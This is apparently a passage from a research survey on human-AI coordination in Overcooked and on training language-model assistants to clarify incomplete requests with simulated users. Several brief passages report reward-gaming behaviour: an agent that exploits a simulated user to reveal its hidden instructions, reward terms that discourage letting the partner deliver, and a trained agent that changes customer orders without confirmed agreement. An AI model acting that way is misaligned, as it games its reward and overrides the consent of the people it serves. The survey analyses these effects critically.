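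Kang and colleagues first tested this with four agents that had to spread out across four goals. There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and all work equally well if everyone follows the same one. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs. When paired with agents from other runs, FCP agents earned 236 points and agents trained with state blocking earned 957.

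The results in Overcooked were less extreme. In this table, a stranger is an agent trained by the same method in a separate run:

| Layout | Self-play, with its own copy | Self-play, with a stranger | FCP, with a stranger | CEC, with a stranger | State blocking, with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
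| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

The 40 people in the human study each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent on each of the five layouts. The state-blocking agent scored highest on every layout. It also had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered.

The comparison favors state blocking more than it appears to, for two reasons. The researchers tuned state blocking separately for each layout, using tests on that same layout. They also list only five training environments for CEC, all based on the standard layouts, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained CEC in a wide range of generated kitchens. CEC's weak results here may therefore be weak evidence about the value of varying the kitchen more widely.

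### Learning during play

An agent that has practised with many partners still needs to work out which kind it has now. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a record of its last five games with the current partner. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learns from the records of 36 agents, each trained with one partner that had a private preference. Given a record of games with one of these partners, it learns to predict what the agent trained with that partner would do in a new situation.

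CooT's network stays fixed after training, but its behavior adapts because its input changes, much as a chatbot can follow an example in a message without retraining. The record of past games is empty before the first game, so CooT needs time to adapt to a new partner. With simulated partners, its scores improved over about the first 15 games. After a switch to a partner with different preferences, it took one to six games to recover. CooT did worse when given more than five past games, probably because the oldest ones no longer reflected how the pair was playing.

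The human study had 36 participants and used only Coordination Ring. Each person played eight games in a row with each of four agents. These are the average scores, along with the scores on the same layout with simulated partners:

| Agent | With real people | With simulated partners |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 38.3 |
| Maximum entropy population (MEP) | 53.0 | 40.3 |
| Imitation of the 36 trained agents | 51.0 | 26.2 |
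| HSP | 40.5 | 41.1 |

MEP is a pool method that rewards its practice partners for behaving differently from each other. With real people, CooT outscored MEP by the equivalent of about half a soup per game, but the reported margins of error overlap. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best agent. Participants rated its adaptivity at 3.1, only slightly above MEP's 2.9.

Scores with simulated partners did not predict scores with people well. HSP scored highest with simulated partners and lowest with people. The imitating agent was far behind with simulated partners but almost level with MEP when people played. Perhaps people found its habits easy to work around, as they did with the stubborn agents in the 2019 study. CooT had a clear lead, though, when Wang and colleagues averaged the simulated results over five layouts.

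*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes another way to adapt within a game. Its agent, PASD, chooses among five or six learned skills, each a short pattern of behaviour. Training rewards the agent for making each skill look similar across partners and distinct from the other skills, so that its choice of skill can reflect what the partner is doing.

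The human study compared PASD with one earlier agent, HiPT, which also uses skills. Of the 25 people recruited, 19 completed the study. The paper's text gives PASD's advantage with people as 22–47%, but the average scores in its table give 30–75%, depending on the layout.

The table below compares the four 2026 human studies. A PACE agent tries to recognise which of its practice partners the current partner resembles, E3T trains agents with partners that sometimes act at random, and GAMMA is the generative method from 2024.

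| Study | People | Layouts | Other agents | Result with people | Result with simulated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CECP) | 73 | 2, one per person | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | Highest average score | Highest average score with cloned humans on 5 layouts |
| Kang and colleagues (state blocking) | 40 | 5 | Self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, GAMMA, CEC | Highest on all 5 | Highest with cloned humans on all 5 |
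| Wang and colleagues (CooT) | 36 | 1 | Imitation, MEP, HSP | 20% above the next best | 7% below the best, on the same layout |
| Ahmad and colleagues (PASD) | 19 | 5 | HiPT | 30–75% higher | 27–74% higher with cloned humans |

The percentages are calculated from the papers' average scores. All four new methods beat the older ones when working with real people, but no study compared any of the four with each other, so the results do not show which is best. They do support the idea that varied practice helps an agent work with strangers.

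### Does a high score show cooperation?

Both cooks get the same reward, so a high score shows that the pair made a lot of soup, but not how they did it. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where each cook has their own area, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents earned 500 points with copies of themselves and 499 with strangers. They hardly needed to coordinate, so a good score on this layout is weak evidence that an agent can coordinate.

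One party may also be doing most of the work. When Carroll and colleagues trained an agent for one of the two positions in this layout, it learned to leave most of the hard work to the cloned human. In Cramped Room, it was the people who adapted, by learning to stay out of the agent's way. Their effort would have raised the score of an agent that made no allowance for them. (Some agents learn to influence what their partner does, which can raise the score in a similar way.)

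A team's score is easier to interpret alongside what the person could have earned alone. Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person can earn roughly 220 points in Cramped Room and 150 in Coordination Ring over 1,200 time steps. A team that scores only slightly more has gained little from a second cook. The 2023 study of CoMeDi included people's solo scores for comparison, but the four studies from 2026 compare trained agents only with one another.

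Biswas and colleagues propose measuring the cooperation itself. Their measure, *constructive interdependence*, is how much partners rely on each other's actions to reach the shared goal. Suppose two pairs of cooks each deliver four soups. In the first pair, each cook makes two soups from start to finish. In the second, one cook puts onions on the counter, and the other picks them up, cooks them and serves the soup. Both pairs get the same score, but one cook's work depends on the other's only in the second pair.

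More interdependence isn't always better, because passing onions back and forth may only slow two cooks down if they can work separately without getting in each other's way. Measuring interdependence is most useful on layouts such as Counter Circuit, where passing items across the counter is quicker. A pair that scores well on these layouts without exchanging anything has probably missed the best plan, or one cook has stopped trying to work with the other.

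The training reward can also favour something other than cooperation. On every layout except Forced Coordination, Ahmad and colleagues subtract 20 points during training whenever the partner delivers a soup. This penalty is one of several extra rewards meant to steer the agent towards tasks that complement its partner's. But a delivery also earns the team 20 points, so if the two are added together, the agent gains nothing from its partner's deliveries and has a reason to make them all itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warned about this kind of incentive in the building game. PASD's higher scores with people are a good sign, but they don't measure whether the agent let people deliver soup when that was the better plan.

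### What the kitchen leaves out

The kitchen is useful partly because it is simple. Ahmad and colleagues point out that both cooks can see everything, so any difficulty coordinating comes from the partner's behaviour and not from missing information. For the same reason, the game can't test whether an agent notices what its partner has failed to see, or tells them about it. Hanabi tests some of this, and Zhang and colleagues mention a newer version of Overcooked in which the cooks see only part of the kitchen.

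The cooks in Overcooked also can't talk. A person who wants the agent to go clockwise can only walk that way and hope it does the same, whereas in a real kitchen they would say so. Partners who could talk would settle most of the conventions in this section in a few words. Overcooked is therefore a hard test of learning from movement alone, but a poor guide to how well an agent would do if it could ask its partner questions.

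Mistakes in these games also do little harm. A collision wastes a moment, and a game may last only a minute, so an agent can try one convention and switch if it fails. A robot carrying hot soup past a real person might not get a second attempt. Short games with strangers provide little evidence of how a pair would work together after a month, when the person has had time to develop habits around the agent.

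Researchers have spent years testing agents on the same few layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, almost all of them concerned with new partners in familiar layouts. When they tested agents on 100 generated layouts that none of the agents had seen, the methods that train on a single layout failed. An agent that can work with any new partner in one layout, such as Coordination Ring, may still fail when the layout changes.

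## How are language-model assistants trained when the user's request is incomplete?

A person who tells a chatbot to book a table for Friday has left out the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. The chatbot can guess these details or ask about them. In the building game, the agent learned the plan by watching someone place blocks, but a chatbot sees only messages, so it has to learn most of what it needs from the conversation.

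### Conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a plan for training language models with a simulated user and a judge. The actions are messages, the state is the conversation so far, and the goal parameter is the task description or the set of tests. The user and the agent take turns until the user ends the conversation. Some later projects use parts of this plan. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), for example, the judge has access to the intent behind each simulated conversation and can check whether the agent served it.

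Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define the *conversational assistance game* formally. Its shared reward is

G(s, θ) − C

where G measures how well the final state s serves the goal θ and counts only once, at the end. C is the cost to the person of reading questions, answering them and receiving wrong actions. G can take intermediate values, so the agent doesn't always need to know everything about θ. If it knows that the person wants a cheap Italian restaurant, it can probably book a good one without finding out which they would have named.

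As with the pie in the earlier example, the agent should ask when the answer is worth more than the interruption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider that the person may correct a wrong guess. Suppose two restaurants are equally likely, the right one is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, and answering a question or correcting a mistake subtracts 1 point. If the booking is final, guessing earns 5 points on average and asking earns 9, so the agent should ask. If the person can correct the booking, guessing earns 10 points half the time and 9 the other half, for an average of 9.5, so the agent should guess.

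Their program, REVOIR, makes this kind of comparison without any training. A language model lists possible intents and simulates the answers to a question, and the program asks the question only if that looks better than acting now. On a household-planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) also represent the agent's belief as a list of goals in ordinary language, and they update the list as the person talks. REVOIR has to repeat its simulations at every turn, whereas training could teach the model to ask good questions without them.

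### Why scoring one reply at a time discourages questions

RLHF usually scores single replies, and an answer that looks complete tends to score higher than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words, without specifying which splitting tool to use or whether to clean up the text first. One reply is a full function that also removes punctuation and common words, which the person never asked for. The other is a question about the tool and a few other choices.

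The researchers compared two replies to an incomplete coding request, one that provided a function and one that asked a clarifying question. A judge of helpfulness rated the function higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of the code, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the function when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, in which the person answered and the agent wrote a correct function.

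Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by the conversations it leads to. Their *multiturn-aware reward* for a reply m is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

where h is the conversation so far, g is the person's goal and f is the rest of the conversation. E is an average over possible continuations, which the agent and a simulated user play out. The reward for a whole conversation is approximately

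R* = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S compares the final result with a reference solution. The middle term penalizes length, so asking more questions lowers the agent's reward. J is a language-model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a similar objective, in which the agent earns reward for the task and loses reward for more turns and longer messages.

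To save computing time, Wu and colleagues simulate only the next few turns. Two turns gave a good balance between cost and results. They used the scores to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (8B). One of their methods was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table compares the DPO version that practised in new simulated conversations with the original model and with the original model under instructions to ask questions:

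| Task | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (% passing tests) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement over the middle column. The absolute gains are only about 2 to 4 points.

On a test it was not trained on, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from about 10%. In a writing study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the original. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

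### Which reply earned the reward?

Simulating the rest of the conversation for every reply takes a lot of computation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead works out which replies helped in 15,000 finished conversations. The agent has to write a Python function from a short description that leaves out details, such as how to handle unusual inputs. A simulated user sees a reference solution and answers the agent's questions about it for up to ten rounds. The agent earns 1 point if its function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

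Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at this task 22.4% of the time when it could talk to the simulated user first, compared with 6.9% when it had to write the function immediately.

A single point at the end doesn't reveal which of the agent's replies earned it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. Zhou and colleagues address it with a *critic*, a second language model that scores each reply. The critic has privileged information, because it sees the reference solution c and the agent doesn't. Its score for a reply of L tokens (words or pieces of words) is

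A = (1/L) Σ log [π_critic(token | o, c) / π_start(token | o, c)]

where o is the conversation so far, including the earlier tokens of the reply. π_critic is the probability the critic gives each token, and π_start is the probability the same model gave it before it was trained as a critic. A reply scores highly if this training has made its tokens more likely.

The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. Training minimises

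−log logistic(β ΣA⁺ − β ΣA⁻)

where ΣA⁺ and ΣA⁻ are the total scores of the agent's replies in the better and the worse conversation. The logistic function turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the better conversation's total rises above the other's.

If the reference solution treats empty files as a special case, a critic with access to it can give a high score to a question about empty files, even in a conversation that later went wrong. Once trained, the critic ranks 16 possible replies at each turn. The researchers then use DPO to train the agent, which never needs the reference solution itself, to favor replies in the top half.

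The 8B agent trained this way succeeded on 40.4% of the test tasks, the same as GPT-4o without extra training. DPO on whole conversations, with no critic, reached 34.4%. When Zhou and colleagues hid the reference solution from the critic, success fell to 31.2%, so the critic helped only when it could see the solution. With a 70B agent, the full method reached 45.6%, compared with 41.8% for DPO without a critic.

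Microsoft took part in CollabLLM and Meta in SWEET-RL, but both papers describe research on openly available Llama models, not the training of a product. They don't show whether developers train their widely used assistants this way.

### The same credit for every turn

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without a critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of attempt i is

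Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / SD

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) are those of the whole group. If four of eight attempts succeed, the mean and the SD are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group teaches the agent nothing.

The training algorithm then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all the tokens the agent wrote, of

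min(ρA, ρ′A)

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and ρ′ is the same ratio kept within fixed limits, which stops one update from changing the model too much. Tokens from successful attempts become more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely.

Every turn in a conversation gets the same advantage, A. Suppose the agent asks for a missing date, gets it, and then repeats a failed search until it runs out of turns. The question and the searches all get an advantage of −1. Over many attempts, useful questions should still appear more often in successful conversations, so equal credit can work, but the signal is noisy.

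In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) show that training an agent to ask clarifying questions can work very well when the request is vague from the start. They take a detailed description of a photograph, remove 1 to 15 details, and rewrite the rest as a short request. The agent asks one question for each missing detail, then writes a full description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the missing details that this description includes. They train the agent with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

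When a simulated user answered every question, training raised the share of details Qwen3-8B recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the agent could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. Giving each turn equal credit probably worked well here because nearly every turn was a question and each recovered detail raised the reward. When the agent could choose when to stop asking, it asked too few questions, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

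The simulated user in this study has instructions never to volunteer details, and such a rule can affect what an agent learns. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent earned reward for finding out more about the goal. It learned to ask whether the person wanted to add anything else, and the cooperative simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its instructions, so the researchers had to use a stricter simulated user for training.

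### When part of the reply never arrives

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, study a different gap, in which the person states a detail but the agent doesn't receive it. Each sentence in the simulated user's replies has a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with a marker meaning "inaudible". If the reply is "The train is for Tuesday. There are three of us", the agent may receive the marker followed by "There are three of us". The opening message always arrives whole. The simulated user still sees its own complete reply, so, like a caller on a bad line, it may not know which words were lost.

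The agents are Qwen3.5 models with 2 or 4 billion parameters. In ToolWOZ, they use software tools to book restaurants, hotels and trains and to find attractions. In the retail part of a second benchmark, τ²-bench, they handle customer service for a shop. The task, the simulated user's instructions and the reward are the same whether or not sentences are missing.

These are the success rates on ToolWOZ for the 4B model, which Bao and colleagues trained with GRPO:

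| Replies during training | Complete replies in the test | 20% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 85.5% | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% missing | 84.0% | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% missing | 85.9% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| A mixture of the three levels | 86.1% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Rising from complete to 40% missing | 86.5% | 80.1% | 75.4% |

The score of an agent trained with complete replies drops from 85.5% to 74.6% when 40% of the sentences are missing. Training with missing sentences does not reliably help. The best agent trained this way scores 3.2 points more than the one trained with complete replies, but Bao and colleagues trained each of these 4B agents only once, and three runs of the same 2B set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points.

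On τ²-bench, the 4B agent trained with complete replies dropped from 53.9% to 41.2%. Agents trained with a fixed level of missing sentences did no better when 40% of sentences were missing, and scored 7 to 9 points lower when the replies were complete. Similarly, Pranav M R and colleagues found that practising with simulated users who might stop answering early gave the agent no clear advantage with such users later.

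### Why more questions did not help

Bao and colleagues also told the agent that replies might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat them. On ToolWOZ, the agent then asked for a repeat five times as often after a reply with missing sentences. With 40% of sentences missing, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the model trained with complete replies, but both changes are within the noise.

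To find out what would have helped, the researchers picked 150 points in ToolWOZ conversations where a needed detail seemed to have been lost, and continued each conversation from there in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask the user once, at that point, to repeat what they had said achieved 41% of this gain. Making it ask whenever anything was missing achieved only 12%, and giving it a list of the missing booking details achieved 14%.

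The 41% is probably too high. A later check found that the labels were wholly or partly wrong in 45 of the 150 cases, mostly because no required booking detail had been lost. In the other 105, asking once recovered 25% of the gain, so a well-timed question helps but leaves most of the loss.

A small model may have trouble tracking which details it has already received. When Bao and colleagues asked the 4B agents which booking details the customer had not yet provided, the agents listed 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those they had received. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, listed 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. These figures are rough because they also rely on the faulty labels, but they suggest that larger agents might handle lost sentences better.

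This may also help explain why training helped so much with vague image requests and so little on τ²-bench. In the image task, the original model asked poor questions and had much room to improve. On τ²-bench, the trained agent already asked in 76% of the cases where it lacked an identifier such as an order number, and 94% of those gaps were eventually filled. Lost identifiers account for only about one point of the 12.7-point drop. The agent can also see from the marker that something is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention the day leaves no such sign.

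Training had a more worrying effect on τ²-bench, where the final state of the shop's database determined success. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed change was missing, the untrained 4B agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. The agent earned no reward for checking that the customer had agreed. If simulated customers nearly always say yes, going ahead usually produces the right database and saves a turn. But if a real customer's "no" were missing, the agent might change the order anyway.

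### Comparing turns that reach the same situation

Bao and colleagues' method, *state-grouped policy optimisation* (STAGPO), assigns credit to individual turns without a critic. Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the person, about what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried. The training program then looks across different attempts at the same task for turns whose notes describe the same situation.

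For example, two attempts match if both are about to book a restaurant, both know the area, the type of food and the number of guests but not the day, and both have just had search results. The values themselves don't have to match. Each matching turn has a discounted return

G = γ^(T − t) R

where R is the final reward, T − t is the number of turns left and γ is 0.95, so faster success counts for more. The turn's extra credit is

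(G − average G of the matching turns) / SD

kept between −3 and 3. SD is again the standard deviation of the rewards over all attempts at the task. STAGPO adds this to the usual GRPO advantage. Turns with too few matches keep the GRPO advantage alone.

This table works through an example based on one in the paper. Four of eight attempts succeeded, and three of the eight reached the same situation:

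| What the agent did next | Result | G | Extra credit | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the day | Success 3 turns later | 0.86 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asked for the day | Success 5 turns later | 0.77 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Booked without the day | Failure | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

GRPO would give these turns +1, +1 and −1. The extra credit helps because it compares the agent's choices from the same starting point. An attempt that had already lost more information by then would be in a different group. The notes don't have to be correct, since the turns still match if the agent makes the same mistake in several notes. Bao and colleagues had earlier tried rewarding accurate notes, but the notes' accuracy was unrelated to success within a group of attempts, so the reward only added noise.

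They compare STAGPO mainly with GRPO agents that started from the original model. But STAGPO starts with a short warm-up, in which the model learns to imitate 33 of its own training conversations. The table adds the runs that separate the two effects, with 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing:

| Test and model | GRPO | GRPO with warm-up | STAGPO without warm-up | STAGPO with warm-up |
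|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolWOZ, 2B | 72.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 76.8% |
| ToolWOZ, 4B | 74.8% | 77.2% | – | 81.5% |
| τ²-bench, 2B | 24.0% | 39.6% | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 39.2% | 37.5% | – | 42.7% |

STAGPO with the warm-up scores highest in every row, but the warm-up accounts for some of the gain. On τ²-bench with the 2B model, this combination beats plain GRPO by 16.6 points, but GRPO with the same warm-up comes within a point of it. On ToolWOZ, the 2B model without the warm-up does worse with STAGPO than with GRPO. One likely reason is that its notes seldom match. The share of turns that fell into a group rose from 30% to 48% during training with the warm-up, but fell from 24% to 19% without it.

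The best evidence that the grouping itself helps comes from the 2B model on ToolWOZ. An agent that had the warm-up and wrote the same notes, but trained with ordinary GRPO, scored 60.1%, compared with 76.8% for STAGPO.

STAGPO also slightly changes the answer about training with incomplete replies. When Bao and colleagues trained agents with STAGPO on complete replies and tested them with 40% of sentences missing, the 2B agent scored 72.9% on ToolWOZ and the 4B agent scored 80.8%. Training with the missing sentences raised these scores to 76.8% and 81.5%. The 4B agent therefore achieved nearly all of its improvement over GRPO without training on incomplete replies.

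## Does training against a simulated user carry over to real people?

Most of the agents in the previous section practised with a language model that played the person. This simulated user is part of the training environment because its replies determine what the agent has to deal with next. If it always answers every question in full, an agent can safely ask five questions in one message. A real person might answer only the first, and the agent has never had to continue from there.

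*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

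These figures show that simulated users make a test too easy. They don't show what practising with such users does to an agent.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same agent several times, each time with a different simulated user, and kept the judges, the scoring rules and the training algorithm the same. There were four main simulated users, all based on the 14B model Qwen2.5:

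- *Role-play 1* has instructions to act as a person with a given goal who makes little effort and occasional mistakes. The instructions come from CollabLLM.
- *Role-play 2* has the same instructions, but the opening message comes from a real conversation.
- *Role-play 3* also starts with a real message. In each conversation it gets a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking side questions.
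- The *fine-tuned* user starts with a real message too, but the researchers trained it to predict what people wrote next in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also learned when people stop. This is behaviour cloning, as in the Minecraft human models.

The hidden goal in each conversation is a short summary of what a real WildChat user wanted, such as turning a website into a PDF. A language model wrote these summaries from the original conversations. The simulated user receives the summary, but the agent receives only the messages. After at most five rounds, two language models that are also given the summary rate the agent's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The agent was a 3B version of Qwen2.5 that could already follow instructions. Each training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

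### What people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants chose a topic from a list and saw replies from two unnamed agents side by side. They picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there for at least five rounds. In these results, a tie counts as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first agent | 95% confidence interval |
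|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play 1, against the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with role-play 1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the agent trained with role-play 1 over the model it started from. They slightly preferred the agent trained with the fine-tuned user, choosing it about 58% of the time. Some called its writing more personal and natural, while others found it too long.

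Role-play training can still help people. CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing user, and people were more satisfied with it than with its starting model. It was a larger agent, and the reference text in its reward may have made that reward more reliable than a judge's impression.

The study with people also does not show why the fine-tuned user did better. The fine-tuned user differs from role-play 1 in both its opening messages, which are real, and its later ones. No participants tried the agents trained with role-play 2 or 3.

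### Which part of the realism mattered

The researchers tested all the agents on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real WildChat conversations kept out of training. Each agent reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Three language models that had no part in training then check the reply against about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the starting model |
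|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play 1 | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play 2 | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play 3 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between role-play 1 and the fine-tuned user. The other 4.9 points separate the fine-tuned user from role-play 2, which has the same openings, so the later messages matter too. The ranking was the same with a 1.5B agent.

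A larger model helped the fine-tuned user more than the role-playing one. With fine-tuned users of 7B, 14B and 32B, the agents met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, with most of the gain coming between 14B and 32B. When the researchers switched role-play 3 to the newer Qwen3 models, the agents met 57.5% with the 14B version and 59.2% with the 32B, compared with 57.7% for the original. A more capable language model apparently isn't much better at role-playing an ordinary person.

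The advantage of the fine-tuned user over role-play 1 was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on whether the agent can solve the problem. WildBench may also understate the benefit because it asks for a single reply to a fixed conversation, so an agent gets no credit for a question that would have led to better code two messages later.

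In an appendix, the researchers compare these agents with one that never practised with a simulated user. It read real conversations up to some point and wrote the next reply, which the same two judges scored. This agent met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, about the same as the agent trained with the fine-tuned user and more than any of the three trained with role-playing users.

WildBench favours the single-reply method because it tests the same task that the method trains. In simulated conversations of up to five rounds, the agent trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-reply agent, but no people compared the two. There is good evidence that a realistic simulated user is better than a role-playing one, but much less evidence that simulating whole conversations is worth the extra effort.

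### Tests with unfamiliar simulated users

A study with people is expensive, so Suh and colleagues also paired each agent with simulated users it had not trained with. One of these was a second fine-tuned user, based on newer WildChat conversations with different GPT models. The table shows some of the average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Starting model | Trained with role-play 1 | Trained with role-play 3 | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
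|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

With role-play 1 as the partner, the trained agents look almost equally good. A developer who tested the agents only with their training partner would therefore miss most of the differences between them. These differences show up with the fine-tuned partners and grow as the conversation goes on.

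Suh and colleagues suggest that tests with unfamiliar simulated users could stand in for tests with people. The simulated tests agree with the human study on the ranking but not on the size of the gains. The agent trained with role-play 1 scored about 12 points higher than the starting model with either fine-tuned partner, yet people didn't prefer it. The scores in this table come from the same two judges that supplied the reward in training, so the agent may have learned partly to score well with those judges. The human study covered only writing, which could also explain some of the discrepancy.

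### When the task has strict requirements

Fine-tuning on real messages has not worked as well for customer service. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to act like users or sound human, and none resembled people as closely as the best role-playing models did. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions about who the customer is and what they want.

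Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found a similar weakness in Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user. Only 14.1% of that user's conversations were valid. A conversation counts as valid if the simulated user conveys at least 80% of the goal's details, ends the conversation, avoids basic errors such as copying out the goal, and passes as human on at least one of three automatic tests. Role-playing models had the opposite problem, with GPT-5.6 Sol sticking to the task but passing as human only 10.2% of the time.

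Gul and colleagues fine-tuned their own simulated user, UserLM-2.0, and then rewarded it both for conveying the goal and for sounding human. It reached 46.2%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, also reward a simulated user for messages that a judge cannot distinguish from a real person's.

The agent people liked best was trained with a simulated user whose conversations were valid only 14.1% of the time. Wandering off the task probably does less harm in open-ended writing, where real people also change their minds, than in a task like booking. If a simulated user never mentions the booking date, success can be impossible, and the agent gets a low reward for a failure it couldn't have prevented.

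Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, train a simulated user for this kind of work. It imitates 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing what counts as good enough. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in the person's role when tested with each of nine simulated users that were new to both groups. As the previous subsection showed, gains measured with simulated users may overstate the benefit to real people.

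Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds on τ-bench with 63.6% of real users and 82.4–84.4% of users simulated by leading language models. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with real users for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same human data, part of the larger gap that Phan and colleagues report is due to the newer agent.

### Taking the reward from the simulated user

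In all of Suh and colleagues' training runs, outside judges decided how well the agent had done. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, have the simulated user decide instead. The method has three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads real WildChat conversations and infers what the person thought of each reply, using the person's next message as evidence. It writes down a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few other details. If the person wrote "try something different", for example, the rating might be 2.
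2. A smaller model, Gemma 3, learns to produce this private evaluation first and then the person's next message.
3. The agent practises with this simulated user. Its reward is the average of the private ratings, which it never sees.

The researchers compared this reward with the scores of an outside judge, a 14B Qwen2.5 model. The agent was a 1.5B model trained in conversations of up to three rounds. The simulated users were all 4B models.

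| Simulated user | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met | Computing (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-play | Outside judge | 39.8% ± 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Role-play | Its own ratings | 40.5% ± 0.2 | 2.1 |
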